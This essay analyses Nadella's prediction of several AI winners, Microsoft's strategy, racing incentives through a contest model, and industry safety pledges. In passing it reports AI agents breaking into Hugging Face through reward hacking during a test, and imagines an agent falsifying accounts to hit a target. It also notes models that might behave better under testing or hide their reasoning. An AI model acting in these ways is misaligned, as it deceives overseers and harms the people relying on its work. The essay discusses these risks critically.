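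Investors don't expect Anthropic's models to become a commodity with thin margins. The company listed its shares on November 19, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, about 22 times the $80 billion of annualized revenue that Sacra estimated for October. Before the listing, PitchBook had calculated that even a valuation of $965 billion would require gross margins of 40% to 50% and at least $345 billion of revenue in 2030. It estimated that a fair price would be 70% to 81% lower if gross margins fell below 35%. A share price reflects only a forecast, and investors have been badly wrong about new technologies before.

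The coding market shows that an early lead may not last. Dylan Patel estimated that AI coding tools were earning about $500 million a year at the end of 2024, nearly all of it from GitHub Copilot. A year later the market was earning $5 billion to $6 billion a year. Copilot's revenue had roughly doubled, but its share had fallen below 25%. Nadella replied that Microsoft has a smaller share of cloud computing than it once had of older business computing, but makes far more money from the cloud. A quarter of a huge market can indeed be a better business than all of a small one, but Microsoft lost most of the coding market to newcomers even though it had GitHub, the programmers and the scaffolding.

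### Why Microsoft wants cheap models

Microsoft sells computing and applications, and both are worth more to customers when models are cheap and plentiful. Suppose an insurer will pay $100 to have a batch of claims processed, and the work uses $20 worth of computing. If only one developer has a model that can do the work, it can keep most of the remaining $80. If five developers have one, they will bid the price down. The insurer will keep some of the $80, some will go to whoever sells the software around the model, and some will pay for processing claims that weren't worth automating before. Microsoft sells both that software and the computing for the additional claims.

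Anthropic's newer products give Microsoft another reason to worry about a powerful developer. Claude Docs and Claude Slides let people write documents and make presentations inside a conversation with Claude, and Cowork takes on longer office tasks. Anthropic began merging Cowork into its main product in September 2026. A company that regularly works this way may question whether it still needs to pay for Word and PowerPoint. Anthropic is both a rival and a supplier, since Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry and Claude connects to Microsoft 365.

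But Microsoft's interests conflict. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI and collects a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. If models became commodities, that stake would lose most of its value, and OpenAI might struggle to pay for the computing it has promised to buy from Azure. Microsoft would probably benefit most from a handful of strong developers, including OpenAI, that all depend on the cloud.

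### Concentration in the platform

Battelle criticized Nadella's June essay, arguing that its solution would have every firm relying on companies like Microsoft. The worry is that a market with many models could still have a few gatekeepers. Cable TV viewers, similarly, can choose among hundreds of channels but may have only one company to buy them from, and it takes a cut of whatever they watch.

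Nadella expects Microsoft to charge for the tools each AI agent needs, as it does for each person, and it could do so whichever company made the model. He also said that programmers who use rival coding agents still store their code on GitHub, and that 80% of the developers joining GitHub ended up using some part of Copilot.

Open-weight models might even make customers more dependent on the big clouds. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than any one chip has. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. The developers it surveyed complained most often about the cost of infrastructure. Most companies that want the best open model will therefore rent it from somebody with a data center.

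If computing stays scarce, the companies that own it may earn more from AI than the developers do. Anthropic has already committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming decades, mostly on computing and infrastructure, of which at least $121 billion is for hosting by Google. Its computing and infrastructure costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% the quarter before.

Nadella's test of whether a company could replace its AI model without losing its expertise also applies to cloud providers. A company could ask what would happen to its documents, permissions, archives and staff accounts if it left Microsoft. For many companies, leaving would be much harder than switching from GPT to Claude.

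This criticism has good replies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their clouds, so a customer who dislikes Azure's prices can get the same model elsewhere. Since April 2026 OpenAI has also been free to sell through any cloud. Smaller companies compete too. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

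Nadella replies that a cloud provider has to stay open to survive, because a single family of models it bet on might fall behind. He also says companies should have to compete separately in computing, models and applications, and that others can succeed alongside Microsoft. Copilot's loss of market share is better evidence for that last claim than his promises, because it shows that owning the platform didn't let Microsoft keep competitors out.

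These replies show that no one company controls the platform, but not that leaving it is easy. The cloud market, with three or four large providers, might be more concentrated than the model market, which has at least half a dozen serious developers. But a cloud provider with too much power can overcharge its customers, whereas Nadella fears that a dominant model would learn their trade and replace them. That distinction holds only if Microsoft, which also builds models, keeps its promises about customers' data.

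### Why an interest is not a refutation

Nadella would have a motive to say that models will become interchangeable whether or not it were true. That is a reason not to take his word for it, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in the outcome. Anthropic published its results to sell shares, Mozilla promotes open source, and SemiAnalysis sells research on AI companies' finances. Developers who say that the first company to reach AGI will win everything use that claim to raise money. Rejecting Nadella's prediction because it suits Microsoft would therefore mean rejecting the opposite prediction too.

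There is plenty of independent evidence for Nadella's claim that rivals stay close. Raschka and Epoch AI, which sell neither models nor cloud computing, both find open models only months behind. His claim that most of the value will go to whoever owns the scaffolding has weaker support. The account of his main example, Unilever's cheaper trade-claims system, comes from Microsoft. Cursor's model, which is built on an open one, provides some independent support. But model developers' own tools have done very well, and GitHub Copilot, which had the best position of any scaffolding in the industry, lost three-quarters of its market in a year.

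## Whether expecting several winners eases the pressure to race

A developer that expects the first company with AGI to take the whole market has a strong reason to skip a month of safety testing. If Nadella is right and several companies will do well, a developer loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to skip the testing. The market he expects would then make AI safer as well as cheaper.

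### A contest for two prizes

Economists often study races with a model that Gordon Tullock developed to explain lobbying. Two rivals each choose how much to spend, and neither gets the money back. Each one's chance of winning first prize is its share of the total spending, and the loser gets second prize. A company that spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a 75% chance of first prize.

G is the difference between the prizes. If one company spends x and its rival spends y, the company's average profit is the second prize, plus G times x/(x + y), minus x. An extra unit of spending raises its chance of winning by about y/(x + y)², so its average profit is highest when G times that increase equals one unit. Identical rivals spend the same amount, so the increase becomes 1/(4x), and each company spends a quarter of G.

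| First prize | Second prize | Each company spends | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 60 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 600 | 400 | 50 | 450 |

Splitting the same 100 more evenly cuts spending by four-fifths, and both companies end up richer. But if the market grows tenfold and the more even split stays the same, each company spends 50, twice what it spent when the winner took the whole smaller market. Spending depends on the gap in money between the larger and smaller shares, so a fairly even split of an enormous market can still produce a fierce race.

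The AI market is growing fast. eWEEK's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* puts Microsoft's AI revenue after the April 2026 agreement at more than $37 billion a year, up 123% from a year earlier. If the whole market grew at that rate, the leading company's lead in market share over the second would have to shrink by more than half each year to keep its lead in revenue from growing.

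### What the model leaves out

In this model both companies get a prize. With more companies than winners, the most important gap may be between the last winner and the next company. If three developers end up with 30 each and the rest get nothing, the leader has no reason to race against the third, but the fourth gets 30 less than the third. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have formed a duopoly, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, there are already two winners, and a company in Microsoft's position would still have to race to become the third.

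The model also assumes that both companies expect the same prizes. Suppose instead that one expects 60 for first place and 40 for second, its only rival expects 100 and 0, and each knows what the other expects. The first company spends about 3. Its rival spends about 14 instead of 25 because it has less spending to beat, so one company's belief in several winners can reduce the other's spending too. But if a second rival also expects a single winner, the two rivals spend 25 each whatever the first company does. The first company then does best by spending nothing, since spending one unit would give it only about a 2% chance of gaining 20, worth 0.4 on average. Microsoft has at least three strong rivals in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its restraint would slow the field only if most of them came to share Nadella's view.

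Real developers also have to win repeatedly. Nadella expects several winners largely because rivals can copy a good model quickly, but quick copying also shortens the time for which a lead is valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic were already in a market with several strong companies, yet both more than doubled the pace of their releases while open models were catching up faster.

The model doesn't include safety, but it is easy to add. Suppose skipping its final tests would raise a developer's chance of first place from 50% to 60%. With prizes of 100 and 0, skipping them is worth 10. With prizes of 60 and 40, it is worth 2. If the developer expects untested models to cost it an average of 5 in lawsuits and lost customers, it will skip the tests in the first case and run them in the second. With prizes of 600 and 400, skipping is worth 20, so the developer again has a reason to skip them unless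 its expected losses have grown with the market.

That is the best case for thinking that Nadella's outlook makes AI safer, but it depends on the developer bearing the losses from its own mistakes. If skipping the tests also creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs other people 100,000, the average harm to them is 100, far more than any of the gains above. Dividing the prizes more evenly makes cutting corners less tempting, but it gives developers no reason to include this harm in their calculations.

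### What Microsoft builds

Microsoft still spends like a company in the race. It reported $34.9 billion of capital spending for the quarter that ended in September 2025. That November, Nadella told Patel that the company tries to increase its training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. While showing Patel a new data center near Atlanta, he said it offered about ten times the capacity that OpenAI had used to train GPT-5. The site was the second of Microsoft's Fairwater design, after one in Wisconsin, and the company planned to connect such sites to work together on a single training run.

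Some of this spending doesn't fit the contest model, because Microsoft can still rent out a data center if it loses the race. Microsoft also passed up a chance to build faster. In the same interview, Dylan Patel said that Microsoft gave up some planned sites in late 2024, and that Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took them. Nadella replied that he didn't want to build a business around hosting one customer.

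By 2026 Microsoft was short of computing capacity. According to 卜's *微软CEO深度访谈*, an account of Nadella's June interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, Nadella divided it among large cloud customers, Microsoft's own applications and its own research. He refused to sell raw chips to the many new AI laboratories, although he called that easy money. He expected the leading laboratories to build their own infrastructure eventually, so he didn't want the cloud business to depend on them. This is sensible for Microsoft, but a new laboratory that can't rent enough chips won't become one of several winners.

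Microsoft trained MAI-1 preview, its first in-house foundation model, on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, when xAI was already using more than 100,000 chips for its Grok models. In August 2025 MAI-1 preview entered the text rankings of LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, in 13th place. That April Suleyman had told CNBC that Microsoft's strategy was to stay three to six months behind the leaders because that was cheaper. In November Nadella told Patel that Microsoft would build a world-class superintelligence team, but that he didn't want to waste training capacity duplicating OpenAI's GPT models.

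Fortune (2026) reported that the seven models Microsoft released in June 2026 included an image model, a coding model and the company's first reasoning model. Microsoft trained them from scratch. In *微软CEO纳德拉：AI时代护城河不在模型，而在公司独有的学习回路*, an account of Nadella's talk at Stanford, 许 adds that the training data was free of copyright problems and included no synthetic data, meaning text written by other models. Microsoft thus chose a slower route than learning from a stronger model's output, which is one of the cheapest ways to catch up. Cautious companies may license the resulting models for the private training that Nadella recommends.

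At the end of 2026 Microsoft's models still trailed those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which had the top scores in Epoch AI's and Raschka's comparisons. Microsoft's own products relied on competitors for difficult work. In June Thompson could find no documentation for running Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for longer office tasks, on anything but Anthropic's models, according to a note in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. Nadella seemed comfortable being behind. In November he told the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit that Microsoft could trail the frontier using far less computing, according to Constantin's *Satya Nadella at DealBook* (2026).

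Microsoft's decision to stay behind the leading labs makes sense if it expects several winners, and it means that Microsoft isn't setting the pace. But the plan works only if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keeps pushing ahead, and a well-funded follower a few months behind gives them another reason to hurry.

### When to slow down or stop

Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission". He also called himself an accelerationist who wanted to go as fast as possible, but he accepted that Microsoft would have to give up some capability so that people could stay in control. For example, a model may do better if it reasons in strings of numbers, but people can check its reasoning only if it uses a language they understand. He called this a very tough trade-off because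 people had always developed technology without such restrictions.

Albergotti thought Suleyman's concern was genuine but that it also suited Microsoft's customers, who would be happy with average intelligence and superhuman reliability. If so, some of the capability Suleyman would give up isn't worth much to Microsoft.

In December 2025 Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that had the potential to run away from people, but he didn't name a test for that potential. According to his own essay, a system with an open-ended ability to improve itself would probably have it from the start. A strict reading of his commitment would therefore forbid all research on such systems, while a loose one would let Microsoft continue until something had already gone wrong.

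Stopping became a much more practical question in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Days later, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI's abilities were outpacing efforts to prevent harm. He promised independent evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, on the same terms as employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on standards that would limit unchecked progress.

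Suleyman answered that it was time for the top laboratories to coordinate, which he said meant "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". He told Herrera that laboratories had discussed such evaluators for years but still had to find a neutral party, define the job, set a date and settle the details with regulators. He wouldn't say whether Microsoft was taking part in any safety pact.

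Disclosure could make an agreement to slow down possible, though it doesn't slow anybody down by itself. No company will hold back if it suspects a rival is secretly moving ahead. A pact between competitors might also break US antitrust law, and AI executives have said they would need the government's consent. Trump had just dismissed the worst scenarios as exaggerated.

Nadella replied to Amodei a day before Suleyman did, backing deliberate pacing but not control by a few companies. According to Free Press Journal, he also welcomed the embedded evaluators and wanted other countries and fields, including academia, to have a say. Including them guards against the leading companies writing rules that lock out everyone else. It also makes an agreement slower to reach, because many more parties than six companies would have to agree.

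On the All-In podcast that week, he said what he would do in the laboratories' place. He compared their situation to a flaw in a database, according to the Chinese translation of the interview in 林 (2026), *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*. An engineer who finds that a database is losing customers' records has to stop and fix it. He said some laboratories may have seen a similar problem before the public did, and in that case they should pause the release until they have dealt with it.

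He split the recent failures into ordinary mistakes, such as badly configured containers, leaked passwords and missing monitoring, and a new kind that science doesn't yet fully understand. The new kind includes reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. As he understood it, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face this way while taking a test of their hacking ability. He wanted better containment, real-time monitoring and a complete record of what each agent does.

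The comparison with a database works well for leaked passwords, which a company can replace quickly. It works less well for reward hacking. A database engineer can reproduce a fault and confirm that it is fixed, but a laboratory might make an agent stop cheating in every test it has and still not know whether the agent would cheat elsewhere. Nadella's rule also requires only the company that found the fault to stop. In the contest model, that company loses ground to a rival that found nothing because it didn't look as hard.

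### The accord that Microsoft didn't sign

On September 29, 2026, Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House and announced an agreement on safety. The six company signatories were Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Their companies each promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

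Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Zuckerberg had the idea while sitting next to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. He circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support for it. The final text is one page long and has no penalties or timeline.

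It is unclear why Microsoft didn't sign the accord. The reason may be that a competitor drafted it in a week for a few companies to sign, while Nadella demands broad representation, but that is only a guess. He doesn't seem to object to its contents. As Constantin notes, he welcomed the accord and the coordination with the government's task force on superintelligence in his December essay. The missing signature is weak evidence about how Microsoft behaves, because the accord is voluntary and has no penalties, so a company could follow every step without signing or sign and ignore them all.

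Microsoft already had a policy of its own, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in February 2025. Under the framework, Microsoft tests its most capable models for three dangerous abilities:

- helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- carrying out cyberattacks
- acting with a high degree of autonomy, which includes doing AI research.

If a model shows early signs of one of these, Microsoft examines it more closely and rates the risk. Microsoft must then add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. If it can't, it has committed to pause development and deployment until the safeguards improve.

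This is more specific than Suleyman's promise to stop, because it names the dangers and describes a procedure. But Microsoft rates the risks itself, and a company under pressure can persuade itself that a risk is medium. The accord's outside auditor would help with that problem. A policy based on tests also works only if the model doesn't behave better during testing.

### Nadella's change of mind on alignment

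In October 2026 Harry Stebbings, who hosts the podcast 20VC, asked Nadella what he had changed his mind about over the past year. Nadella said he used to think that alignment would more or less resolve itself as models grew more capable. Scaling had delivered the abilities he expected, but not alignment. He now thought alignment might be a different, harder kind of problem, according to IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉：以前我认为AI越强大也会越安全，现在不信了* (2026).

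His old view was reasonable, because a weak model often does the wrong thing by misunderstanding the request, and a better one makes fewer such mistakes. But an agent can understand what people want and still do something else to get a higher score. On All-In, Nadella imagined telling an agent to improve a company's working capital, the money it needs for day-to-day business. The agent might falsify the accounts to meet the target, and a very good one might get away with it where a weak one would get caught.

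If alignment came with scale, a company that spent everything on bigger models would also be making them safer, and racing would do much less harm. If it doesn't, developers have to work on safety separately, using researchers and computing that could have helped them get ahead. They then face the same problem as in the example of the skipped tests. So Nadella's admission gives him a better reason to worry about racing than he had in 2025, when he made most of his predictions about the market.

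Two weeks before the podcast appeared, he wrote on X that companies should treat AI models as an insider threat and design their defenses as if someone had already compromised the model. He wanted predictable software around the unpredictable model, along with human controls, good procedures, and new industry standards where the existing ones fall short. Banks treat their staff in much the same way. A clerk can't approve a large payment alone, however trustworthy they seem, so the bank doesn't need to know what the clerk is thinking.

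These controls help a company that uses a finished model more than they help a laboratory training the next one. The worry there is that the new system will be better at getting around controls than people are at designing them.

At DealBook on November 18, Nadella said of alignment, "If it doesn't happen, we are in a world of hurt." According to Constantin, he also thought governments should ban models whose reasoning people can't read. A ban is a better answer to a race than a promise, because every developer gives up the same advantage at once. It would also help a company in Microsoft's position, because a rule that reduces the leaders' capability makes them easier to keep up with.

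He also described a different race, in which AI tools find software flaws too quickly for companies to fix them safely. A bank used to test a critical fix for a week before installing it, he said. Now attackers use a flaw as soon as it becomes known, so the fix goes straight into production, and he expected more outages as a result. He said that AI lets anyone run something like a persistent, state-sponsored hacker. This pressure to skip testing comes from criminals, so dividing the market for models among several winners would not reduce it, and might make it worse if each winner sells a capable hacking tool.

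The week before, an outage had taken down Outlook, Microsoft's email service. Nadella said it had no direct link to the AI problem. He told CNBC that Microsoft should have done the testing beforehand, so the company can evidently test too little even without a race to AGI.

### Caution or playing down the risk

On a generous view, Microsoft's leaders have given up the belief that does most to excuse recklessness. Someone who is sure that the first company to reach AGI wins everything can justify almost any shortcut, especially if a worse company might otherwise get there first. Nadella and Suleyman don't think this way. Microsoft trails the leading AI companies on purpose, holds back some capability so that people can follow a model's reasoning, and has committed in writing to pause.

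On a suspicious view, calm talk about competition and economic growth makes a dangerous technology sound ordinary while Microsoft builds it and rents computers to others who are building it faster. Critics can point to two remarks by Nadella. In June 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that too much talk of doom was making it harder to win over the public (Bellamy 2026, *Microsoft CEO wants people to shut up about AI being bad*). In September he said that the industry was "way too self-obsessed" and that ordinary people want to see the benefits of AI (Endicott 2026, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*). Neither remark means that the danger is small, but his complaint about talk of doom is mainly about its effect on the public, not whether the warnings are true.

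The charge fits Nadella's comments in mid-2026 better than his later ones. He had briefly acknowledged the danger of an AI takeoff as early as February 2025. By November 2026 he was saying that failed alignment would be a disaster and asking for a ban that would bind his own company. *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reports that he was also defending the word "superintelligence" while warning of AI's security risks. He would probably have chosen another word if he had been trying to make AI sound ordinary.

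His change of tone followed the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, when saying such things had become much easier. Actions that cost Microsoft money would be better evidence. The company could stop selling models with unreadable reasoning without waiting for a government ban. It could also delay one of its own models after a failed test and explain why, or publish an outside evaluator's unfavorable report.

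Microsoft's financial position is the other reason for doubt. In the contest model, each company loses whatever it spends, so both would be better off if the race slowed. Microsoft, however, receives part of what the others spend. OpenAI, for example, would need less of Azure's computing if it trained its models more slowly. Expecting several winners may well remove Microsoft's motive to cut corners on its own models, but the company would still have a financial reason to want others to keep racing.
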